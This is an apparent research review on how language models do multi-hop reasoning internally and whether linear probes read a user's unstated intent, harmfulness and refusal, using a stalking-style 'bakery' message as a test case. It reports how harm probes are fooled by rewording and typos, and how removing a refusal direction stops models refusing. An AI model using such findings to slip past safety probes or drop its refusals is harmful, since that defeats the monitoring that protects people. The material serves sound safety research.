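Researchers can study this much more closely in a small model trained from scratch, because they can control every fact it learns. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, using 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, such as "entity 0, relation 0, entity 1".

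Zhang and colleagues trained the model on every fact individually, and on two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The model learned the other 5% (the isolated facts) but never had to combine them with anything. They then tested it on four kinds of new two-hop questions.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | practised | practised | about 100% |
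| Test-OI | isolated | practised | over 80% |
| Test-IO | practised | isolated | almost zero |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | almost zero |

The model could use an isolated fact in the first hop but not in the second, even though it had learned all the facts.

Even the successes took a lot of practice. The training data contained 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for every practised fact. The model memorised these first, learned to answer new Test-II questions only much later, and improved on Test-OI later still. Balesni and colleagues used far less practice, with one two-hop fact for every two single facts. They note that nobody knows whether ordinary training text provides enough.

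#### The first hop: one representation for each entity

The logit lens showed the bridge forming by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues treated the vector there as the model's representation of the bridge, and asked whether that vector was the same when different facts led to the same bridge.

In the Lennon example, suppose the model reaches Lennon through "the performer of Imagine". The researchers replaced the resulting vector for Lennon with one from another description of him, such as "the author of In His Own Write", and checked whether the model still answered "Yoko Ono". They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, because the model might otherwise have already worked out "Yoko Ono" and ignored the new vector.

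Early in training, these swaps usually failed. Swaps using practised facts began to work around when the model began to pass Test-II, and swaps using isolated facts began to work later, as the model improved on Test-OI. So the lower layers gradually learned to produce one "Lennon" representation that later layers could use regardless of its source. The match in timing is only a correlation, but the swaps directly test whether the vectors are interchangeable.

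#### The second hop: mapping instead of reasoning

That leaves the second hop. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the answer. It is at the final position by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers produce the bridge, and the upper layers have to combine it with the second relation to find a new entity. Training has taught the upper layers to do this with the practised facts, but with an isolated fact they have only been trained to output an answer that the lower layers had already found.

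Zhang and colleagues checked this in two ways. First they tried to predict the final layer's vector at the last position from an earlier layer's with a single matrix W:

h(last layer) ≈ W·h(layer 5)

For single facts the prediction was almost perfect, so the upper layers were doing something very simple. For two-hop questions it was much worse.

They also blocked attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, stopping the last position from reading the entity mattered in the lower layers but hardly at all in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, stopping it from reading the position that held the bridge did almost nothing in the lower layers but cut accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. Answering two-hop questions depends on a lookup in the upper layers that doesn't develop when the model learns single facts.

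This would explain why Balesni and colleagues could not fix the problem by storing the second fact in higher layers. Those layers had still learned the fact from the written word "Hay" rather than from a bridge.

It may also explain a result that surprised them. They trained Llama 3 8B on an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a fact from its original training, such as who created that language. Without writing out any steps, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It could answer about 65% of the questions on the second fact alone, so 20% is a substantial share of what was possible. This experiment resembles Test-OI because only the first fact is new, while the experiment with two invented facts resembles Test-OO. Perhaps Llama's original training had already involved using well-known facts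 as second hops. An 8-layer model of made-up symbols can't show whether that happened, but its results follow the same pattern as Llama's.

Biran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both find that the upper layers receive a usable bridge entity but can't do the lookup that the lower layers could have done. The newer work's explanation is that how a model learned a fact determines which of its layers can use it.

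### Two repairs

Zhang and colleagues first retrained only the upper layers. They collected the layer-5 vectors for entities and relations, fed them in pairs into layer 6, and trained the layers above to give the right answer for each isolated fact. This trained the upper layers to start from internal states, without showing them any two-hop question that used an isolated fact. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially after 7,750 training steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training. Because the repair targets the proposed cause and little else, it is the best evidence for the diagnosis. However, it requires knowing which facts are isolated and at which layer the bridge forms.

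The other repair changes the architecture to a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers more than once in a single forward pass. In this case, layers 5 to 8 were copies of layers 1 to 4, so the second half of the network could look up every fact that the first half could. A looped model reuses its early layers on every run, while back-patching requires someone to do this by hand.

For this to work, the vector for a bridge leaving the first loop has to resemble the vector for a word entering it. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's vector at layer 5 with the vector for the same entity's name at layer 1, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

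The looped model scored 97% on Test-IO and 84% on Test-OO, where the ordinary model scored almost zero. Elsewhere the paper gives the looped model's Test-OO score as 60%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, a looped model scored 79% and 66%.

Looping does not always let a model combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a looped transformer on questions whose bridge had not appeared in any two-hop training example, and it answered almost none of them. They then designed Baton, a looped model that passes the bridge to the second loop as the vector of an ordinary token, much as if the model had written the word and read it back. Two of Baton's three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer.

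Real language models, however, learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton that way, its accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, as the model could still recall both facts.

### How many hops current models manage

Frontier models have quickly improved at combining facts within one forward pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

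The Gemini and Opus scores come from prompts with filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at, but no more layers, and it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so Greenblatt counted any reply that contained some as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the scores.

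Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle at most roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of prompts tests how accuracy changes as the chain gets longer. In the shortest version, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade named its airport after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces a name with a description: Belgrade becomes the last capital down the Danube, the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm becomes Einstein's birthplace.

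| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani wrote only 24 prompts, so these figures are rough. But the prompts were new, so memorised answers are unlikely, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

One possible explanation is looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a report in The Information that Astra applies the same layers to its input several times before it produces a token. Subramani suggests that this gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, as the looped repair does in Zhang and colleagues' small model.

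Sheer depth seems a less likely explanation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra could handle chains of small sums about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined Astra's internals to see whether looping is responsible.

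Other models do much worse. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested open models with written reasoning turned off. Three of the largest, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two facts from memory in 37% to 64% of cases, even though each model had already recalled the individual facts correctly. With four facts, none managed more than 12%.

### Why an intent is not just another bridge

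Lennon is a named person whom the model finds with a single lookup, and the answer is either right or wrong. Inferring from the bakery message that "this user is trying to find someone who is avoiding them" depends on several weak cues rather than any single fact, and the conclusion is a matter of degree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 201 people who ask which town a bakery is in are trying to track someone down, which is odds of 1 to 200. Say that an ex who won't reveal an address makes this five times as likely, and that using the sister's posts to find the town makes it eight times as likely again. If the cues are independent, the odds become

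(1/200) × 5 × 8 = 1/5

or about a 17% chance. Neither cue has to come first. Attention can draw on several positions at once, so a network could in principle add up such evidence within a layer or two. That would make an intent less likely than a second hop to arrive too late. Greenblatt's results give this some support. Models were better at adding up the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain of the same number of hops, although the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

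The cues in the bakery message partly depend on each other, though. The sister's posts matter only because the ex has moved away and is probably the person she was visiting. A model has to infer that before it can treat the posts as evidence, and this part is much more like a chain of hops.

Inferring intent also depends more on the prompt than answering trivia does. The user mentions the ex, the silence and the sister, and the model's memory supplies only general knowledge about how people behave. In Detkov and colleagues' tests, the same three models that struggled to combine two facts from memory combined two facts from the prompt every time. Balesni and colleagues say that in the reasoning that matters most for safety, the relevant facts may well be in the context, so their trivia questions could make models look worse than they are.

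But models can struggle to combine facts in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues gave those models a list of connections between randomly named points, they could name a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Smaller models can fail at much simpler tasks. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. The models were told, for example, that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. Asked to choose Bob's birth year from three candidates, the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third by guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

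The biggest difference is that the correct answer to the bakery question doesn't depend on the user's intent, so a model could be excellent at two-hop trivia and still never work out why someone wants to know the town. To name Lennon's spouse, a model has to identify Lennon unless it has a shortcut, so training it to give correct answers also pushes it to find the bridge and use it.

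## Whether a user's unstated intent is represented, and at which layers

A model may still work out why a user wants to know the town, because people's aims affect what they write next, and a network that learns to predict text can use that. The clearest test comes from Kwon's July 2026 experiments on a harmless intent: whether someone who shares something they made wants recognition or criticism.

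### Recognition or criticism

Kwon wrote two messages for each of 60 objects, one from a sender who is proud of the piece and doesn't usually share their work, and one from a sender who wants to hear the flaws before publishing. Both messages about an object end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon gave all 120 messages to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last formatting token, just before the reply.

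As in the bakery messages, the endings match, so any difference must come from the opening. But attention might have carried over a telltale word like "flaws", so Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses only which words a message contains, was trained and tested the same way and got 48% right, no better than guessing. Probes that Kwon trained on randomly shuffled labels never scored above 61%.

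The real probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. This rise is better evidence that the model represents intent than the gap between the probe and the bag-of-words classifier. A bag-of-words classifier treats "flaws" and "faults" as no more alike than "flaws" and "birdhouse", so it can fail on a new phrasing that a list of synonyms would handle. The early layers of a language model already give similar words similar vectors, which may account for some of the 74%. When Kwon dropped the held-out phrasings and let the wording give the label away, the probe scored 100% at every layer, so a perfect score from the earliest layers is a sign that a probe may be relying on wording.

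The intent was just as readable in five other models, from four model families in all. It was also readable, at 99%, in versions of two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so learning to predict text seems to be enough.

One flaw in the design is that only the criticism messages contain a request. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which one sender asks for blunt feedback and the other asks for a celebration with no notes. The probes still scored about 90% to 100% in four models, compared with 69% for the bag-of-words classifier.

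### Intent that the sender never states

These messages state, or nearly state, what the sender wants, but Kwon also tested messages that only imply it. "It's a birthday present for my mom" implies that the sender wants appreciation, and "it's going in my portfolio" implies scrutiny. Probes told the two kinds of message apart 87% to 95% of the time across the six models. The bag-of-words classifier scored 65%, so the wording alone was somewhat informative here.

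A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so a probe could be detecting warmth rather than intent. Kwon separated the two by writing warm and neutral messages for each intent. A probe trained only on the warm messages classified 83% of the neutral ones correctly in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B (chance is 50%). Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 75% to 80%. The directions for intent and warmth were also close to perpendicular. So the probe isn't just detecting warmth, but the signal that carries over between warm and neutral messages is modest, at least in Llama.

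A cleaner contrast was between people who describe a difficulty because they want sympathy and people who do so because they want a solution, where only the situation shows which they want. The bag-of-words classifier scored 57%, and the probes scored 71% to 86%. These models seem to represent harmless intents that they have to infer, though less distinctly than stated ones.

Kwon also took a probe trained only on stated intents and tested it on 23 hand-written messages that didn't state one, like "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". It classified all of them correctly, which hints that the model may represent stated and inferred intents the same way. If this also holds for harmful intents, a component that responds to a stated harmful purpose could respond to an inferred one too. But the messages were few and all by one author, and news of six months' sobriety is easy to recognise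 as something to celebrate.

### Why the best probe direction did not steer

Qwen2.5-3B represented the user's wish for recognition almost perfectly, but in 35% of cases it still offered tips or help the user hadn't asked for.

Kwon first tried to fix this by steering with the difference-of-means direction at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. This didn't work, and stronger steering tended to produce more feedback. Kwon then used the weights of a trained probe as the direction and added it at layer 30. As the strength increased, the share of honoured messages rose from 65% to 82% and then 98%. At even higher strengths, the replies became incoherent.

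According to Kwon, the first failure occurs because the difference of means mixes the intent with the model's existing tendencies, such as how likely it is to offer feedback on each kind of message. A trained probe gives more weight to whatever reliably separates the two intents.

Kwon says the experiments don't show which of the two changes was responsible, but the layer probably matters as well. When Kwon later steered at a range of layers, apparently using trained-probe directions throughout, layer 24 still had almost no effect.

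| Layer in Qwen2.5-3B | Probe accuracy | Messages honoured when steering at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

In Qwen, a probe could read the intent several layers before changing it affected the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller and came earlier. The probe reached 99% by layer 10 of 32, and steering clearly helped from layer 14. If harmful intents followed Llama's pattern, they would be readable with about two thirds of the layers remaining, leaving plenty of layers to act on them, whereas Qwen's pattern would leave far fewer.

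Kwon is cautious about concluding that the intent is lost between the two points, because the same order might also appear for properties that a model uses well, and nobody has run the comparison.

Kwon's steering could also have worked by suppressing criticism in general. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same steering cut feedback from 77% to 7% on messages that explicitly asked for criticism. One would expect this drop whether steering had replaced one intent with the other or just made the model stop criticising. Kwon points out that the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to one fitted to the feedback behaviour, and that none of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. Both facts make a change of intent the more likely explanation, but they don't rule out general suppression.

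Three of the six models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, honoured only 57% to 65% of the messages by default. Steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. The other three honoured 82% to 93% without steering. Probes detected the intent perfectly in all six, so the probe scores did not show which models would act on it.

Asking the model to pay attention didn't reliably help either. An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

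This gap between representation and reply appeared mainly when senders stated what they wanted. It was smaller for inferred intents and varied more between models, partly because a birthday present invites a kind reply anyway. The pattern is reversed for harmful requests, which models refuse far more often when the purpose is stated than when it must be inferred. Kwon's results show that a model can represent an intent and fail to act on it, but not that this happens with inferred harm.

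### What probes for harmful intent have measured

Most probes for harmful intent have been trained on requests that state the harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to fit a direction in each of 12 small models. The average AUROC was 0.98. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the directions caught about 80% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts came from standard collections of direct requests, so little intent had to be inferred.

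The direction found for harm also depends on which tokens it is taken from. In the four models trained as assistants, the direction Llorente-Saguer found from the words of the message was about 73° away from the one found at the last formatting token, although both detected harm well. A probe can therefore work without locating the one place where a model represents harm, if such a place exists.

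#### How the signal grows from layer to layer

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, from September 2026, follows harm through the whole network. It fits a separate harm direction v at each layer and compares it with the last token's activation h, using the cosine

p = (h·v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

In Llama-3.1-8B, p stayed near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8, then rose steadily through the middle layers and ended above roughly 0.4. It did not rise steadily for harmless prompts.

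The information can still be present when the cosine is near zero. A classifier using only the first ten layers scored 80 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while one using every layer scored 86. Replacing the harm directions with random ones still gave 77. Much of the difference between these prompts can be detected in early layers and along almost any direction, as it would be if the two groups just used different words.

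The prompts mix stated and disguised requests, with no separate group of requests whose intent is inferred. Disguised requests crossed the study's detection threshold at around layer 7, and social stereotypes crossed it at around layer 19. The paper says the signal for disguised requests rises steadily because they reveal their purpose gradually. This confuses the order of the text with the order of the layers, since the last token can draw on the whole message from the first layer. If the model first had to infer the purpose of a disguised request, the signal would probably appear late. The early signal may instead mean that the probe learned what disguised requests tend to look like.

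Stereotypes often depend on what a text implies, so their late and unsteady signal may be a better guide to inferred harm. The method also did much worse on two collections of real messages, scoring 65 and 70 in Llama, against 98 on HarmBench's plainly harmful requests. The paper suggests that these collections contain more implicit and context-dependent harm, but acknowledges that their style may also differ from that of the training data, and tests neither explanation.

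#### Biological and chemical misuse

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to catch people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons, whether they ask openly or disguise the request. For the chemical data, a language model wrote pairs of questions on related topics, one asking for prohibited information and the other a legitimate scientific question. This is better than comparing weapons with recipes, but what the user asks for still differs within each pair, whereas it stays the same in the bakery messages.

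These probes also run while the model is answering, over exchanges that average about 3,000 tokens. A high score halfway through may mean that harmful content has started to appear in the answer, so it doesn't show that the model had recognised the user's purpose before it began answering.

Earlier probes raised false alarms when biologists used the ordinary vocabulary of their field. He et al. trace these false alarms to scoring rules that let a few suspicious tokens decide the result. Their rule averages the probe's score over each stretch of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring stretches, so that one alarming word is not enough to trigger an alarm. It caught more harmful exchanges for the same number of false alarms, but still performed poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms. A rule like this suits a long discussion of weapons, but it could easily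 miss an aim that depends on one clause, such as "won't tell me where".

Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than spelling. They were close to chance on encoded text that the model couldn't read, and accurate once the model had learned to read it. They could still be responding to the decoded words rather than to the user's intent.

AI companies have begun to design probes like these for their products. He and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, compare theirs with two designs from January 2026, one from Anthropic and one Google developed for Gemini. They say both designs let the highest-scoring parts of a conversation dominate. Anthropic's probe still raised false alarms after being trained on many harmless technical conversations. The comparison doesn't separate stated from inferred intents, so it can't show whether either probe would respond to the bakery message.

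#### Requests for private information

Privacy is closer to the bakery case, because whether a question is harmful depends on who is asking and why. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), Das and Fioretto study assistants that hold personal records, such as medical histories, and may share only some details with an insurance agent. Their probes detected single requests for forbidden details with close to 100% accuracy in all but the first few layers of three models.

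That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could do very well on the insurance test by remembering prompts. The test has only about 80 different prompts, each combined with 200 personal profiles to make 16,000 examples. Das and Fioretto put no combination of prompt and profile in both the training and the test data, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles.

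The probe could also be detecting the topic. The harmless prompts asked for permitted details in a similar style, so the detail requested was enough to classify them. Das and Fioretto built a second probe by adding together simpler ones that each detected only whether a prompt mentioned a particular sensitive subject, and it reached 98%. A better test of intent would vary who is asking the same question.

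Their set of 450 multi-message conversations comes closer to inferred intent. In each, the user spreads a harmful request over several messages that look harmless individually, so the aim is clear only from the whole conversation. In six models, a probe that tracked how activations changed between messages exceeded 80% accuracy after three messages and peaked above 90%. However, the conversations cover subjects like hate speech and crime, so the probe might have detected a sensitive subject before the model had inferred the aim.

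Das and Fioretto also tried a general harmfulness probe on the insurance prompts. It classified no more than 65% of them correctly at any layer of GPT-OSS-20B. The directions for privacy violations in two scenarios were nearly perpendicular. So if a general harm probe didn't flag the bakery message, the model might still have inferred that the user was looking for someone in hiding, and represented that intent along a direction the probe doesn't measure.

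#### Harm that a probe detects and the model assists

Some models help with requests that a probe has flagged as dangerous. For 62 of the 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that adjust their computation for each token, a probe at layer 20 indicated danger and the model still gave a harmful answer. The model may not have recognised all 62 as harmful, because the probe could have been responding to something other than harmfulness.

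(A study with a promising title measures something else. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), Amram gives a model secret instructions and tests whether another model can tell from its answers what they were. The hidden intentions belong to the AI rather than the user, and the test uses the probability of the text instead of activations.)

### Probes that read topic, wording or the source of a prompt

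The main objection to all these results is that a harm probe may have learned to recognise the vocabulary or format of harmful requests rather than the intent behind them. The strongest case for this objection comes from *False Sense of Security*, in which a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as probes on the same data, with most scores above 95%.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that had classified at least 98% of the original test prompts correctly got only 8% to 37% of the rewrites right, misclassifying most of the harmless questions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded those harmless questions, accuracy on the two collections tested rose to between 83% and 100%. The sentence pattern alone had been enough for the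 probes to classify a question as harmful. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The usual training data make this more likely. Researchers tend to take harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the collections differ in many ways besides harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one popular set all ended with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly didn't. Punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed it.

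In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such differences matter across 18 collections. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training data included other prompts from every collection in the test, but 0.912 when it was tested on a collection left out of training. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Of the features that the harm classifiers relied on most, 28% to 44% were useful only because particular collections were in the training data.

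An AUC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so some signal carries over to new collections. The signal could be harmful intent or words that harmful requests share across collections.

A probe that could succeed using only full stops did not need to detect harmful intent, even if the model represented it well. The failures therefore undermine the claim that these experiments have found a representation of harmful intent, but they are not evidence that models lack one.

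*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added common typing errors to each message, about three characters' worth, which left the sender's intent unchanged. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, a probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. This drop may look like further proof that probes read vocabulary. The probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, so AUC alone would not have revealed the problem.

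The cause seems to be the position where the probe read the activation. A typo rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56°, but within about ten tokens the disturbance shrank to less than 15% of its original size. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and read the activation there, the loss fell from 12 percentage points to 0.6. The misspelled words were still in the message, so a probe that depended on exact spelling should have kept failing. A single position near the end of a message can therefore be unreliable, which is a good reason to check the formatting tokens as well as the question mark.

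### Which result would count for the bakery message

A standard harm probe's score on the bakery message would tell us very little about whether the model represents the user's intent. The probe might give a high score because it reacts to the word "ex" or to the mention of someone refusing to speak. If it was trained on requests for weapons, it may not respond to privacy at all, so the score could be low even if the model does represent the intent.

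A probe trained to separate this message from the version about a friend's invitation could still succeed just by telling "ex" from "friend". Testing it on new phrasings, and on gyms or parked cars instead of bakeries, would make it harder to rely on those two words. So would applying Kwon's method for warmth, using affectionate messages about someone who is hiding and bitter ones about someone who has shared their address. The probe's accuracy should also rise with depth and exceed that of both a bag-of-words classifier and a probe on the first layer.

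Even then, the model might only have stored two separate facts, that someone is keeping their address secret and that a relative's posts mention a bakery. A linear probe can add up evidence from both, so it could succeed even if the model hasn't combined them. A test of whether it has should use facts that aren't suspicious on their own. Each of the four messages below does this with an opening and a clue, followed by "Which town is it in?"

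| Opening | Clue: "My ex's sister's posts tag a bakery." | Clue: "My friend's sister's posts tag a bakery." |
|---|---|---|
| "My ex won't tell me where she lives. My friend wants me to visit." | Looking for someone who is avoiding the user | Planning a visit |
| "My friend won't tell me where she lives. My ex wants me to visit." | Planning a visit | Looking for someone who is avoiding the user |

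The two suspicious messages contain exactly the same words between them as the two innocent ones, so counting words can't help. Adding up separate facts can't help either. Say the activation is just the sum of a vector for the opening, a₁ or a₂, and a vector for the clue, b₁ or b₂. For a linear probe with weights w,

w·(a₁ + b₁) + w·(a₂ + b₂) = w·(a₁ + b₂) + w·(a₂ + b₁)

The left side is the total score of the suspicious messages, and the right side is the total score of the innocent ones. Since the totals are equal, the probe can't score both suspicious messages above a threshold and both innocent ones below it. If a linear probe does separate them this way, on phrasings that weren't in its training data, the network must have combined the opening with the clue.

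Even so, the model may have connected the sister to the person who won't give an address without representing that the user wants to find that person. To test this, one could train a probe on messages from users who say outright that they are trying to find someone who is hiding from them, along with matched harmless messages, and then apply it unchanged to the four messages in the table. If the probe picked out the right two, that would be good evidence that the model had inferred the aim and represented it much as it represents a stated one.

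If that probe failed, a new one trained on inferred intents might still succeed, which would suggest that the model represents stated and inferred intents differently. If both failed, the model might not have inferred the intent, or the probes might have been applied to the wrong part of the model. He et al. got better results from attention and MLP outputs than from the residual stream, by up to 12 percentage points on one measure, so those outputs would be worth testing before concluding that the model doesn't represent the intent.

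The earliest layer at which a probe passes this test roughly indicates where the model has inferred the user's aim, though a probe can miss a signal in earlier layers. Determining whether the model also treats that aim as harmful requires a separate test using the harmfulness direction.

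## The harmfulness and refusal signals and the path between them

A model could represent the aim behind the bakery message without treating it as harmful, or treat it as harmful and still name the town. To tell these cases apart, researchers need separate measures of harmfulness and refusal, but at first they had only one measure that mixed the two.

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues published it in June 2024 after testing it in 13 open chat models. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing most harmful ones, so refusal depends on it. But because chat models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, the difference of means can't show whether the direction represents that a request is harmful or that the model should refuse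 it.

Later work has also questioned whether there is only one such direction. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, mention two of the revisions. Marshall and colleagues (2024) describe refusal as affine, which means that it depends on how far an activation lies along the direction from some reference point other than zero. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe several directions that form a cone. A cone contains every direction that one can make by mixing a few basic ones with weights that are never negative:

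r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) still uses the single direction, but only as a first approximation. If the cone is the better description, a model can refuse two requests along different directions, so a low score on one direction is weak evidence that the model has no refusal signal.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

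Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two signals by looking at cases where chat models accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. In these cases, either harmfulness or refusal is present without the other.

They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and plain requests with no attempt to get around the models' training. First they found the centre of two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they took the activation h for each mistake and compared it with both centres:

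s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive s means the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. The result depended on the activation's position in the prompt.

| Mistake | At the last instruction token | At the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
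| Harmless request that the model refuses | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the user's message, and by whether the model is about to refuse at the end of the formatting tokens. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model. They examined the formatting tokens because models refuse much less often when those tokens are missing.

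They also point out a weakness in this evidence. The model may accept a harmful request because it mistakes the request for a harmless one, in which case the second column could also reflect harmfulness as the model judges it. They had to intervene to rule this out.

#### Changing the judgment or only the reply

One study computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the post-instruction tokens. In Llama 2 the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. However, *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B they are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse it, so whether a model refuses isn't enough to tell if the two directions have different effects.

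Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. This reverses the usual pattern, because the model now has to start with a word that sounds like agreement when it judges a request harmful, and with one that sounds like refusal when it judges the request harmless.

For a request about making a cake, the models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the models normally answer "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

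The harmfulness direction makes a model apologise in one format and say "Certainly" in the other, so it can't just be promoting a particular word. The result for the refusal direction is less clear. A direction that promotes negative words would keep the answer about the cake at "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed. In the bomb example, the refusal direction makes the model deny that a bomb could cause harm, which looks like a push towards the word "No" that overrides the judgment. The test shows that the two directions have opposite effects on the answer, but it doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged.

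On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related objection, that a model that says "No" has answered the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer it. A co-author replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is to bring out words of refusal. The co-author added that without the two fixed answers, steering produces some replies that decline and some that say something like "No".

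Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the harmfulness half of the test on newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in the first test but none in a stricter version that compared it with random directions of the same size. The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is therefore good for some models but doubtful for at least one widely used model.

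Another problem is that a prompt's score along the harm direction can depend on the prompt's final token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the final token explained the scores in 71 of 75 training runs. After a correction for the final token, some signal remained, and models trained on the same data still tended to give high scores to the same prompts (a correlation of 0.74 in most of the groups). The bakery messages avoid this problem because they all end with the same question mark.

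#### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a safeguard, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster that its last instruction token falls into. It was about as accurate as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, and sometimes much better. On harmful requests with persuasive wording, Latent Guard in Qwen2 classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same after they retrained models to accept harmful instructions, which is further evidence that it doesn't depend on refusal.

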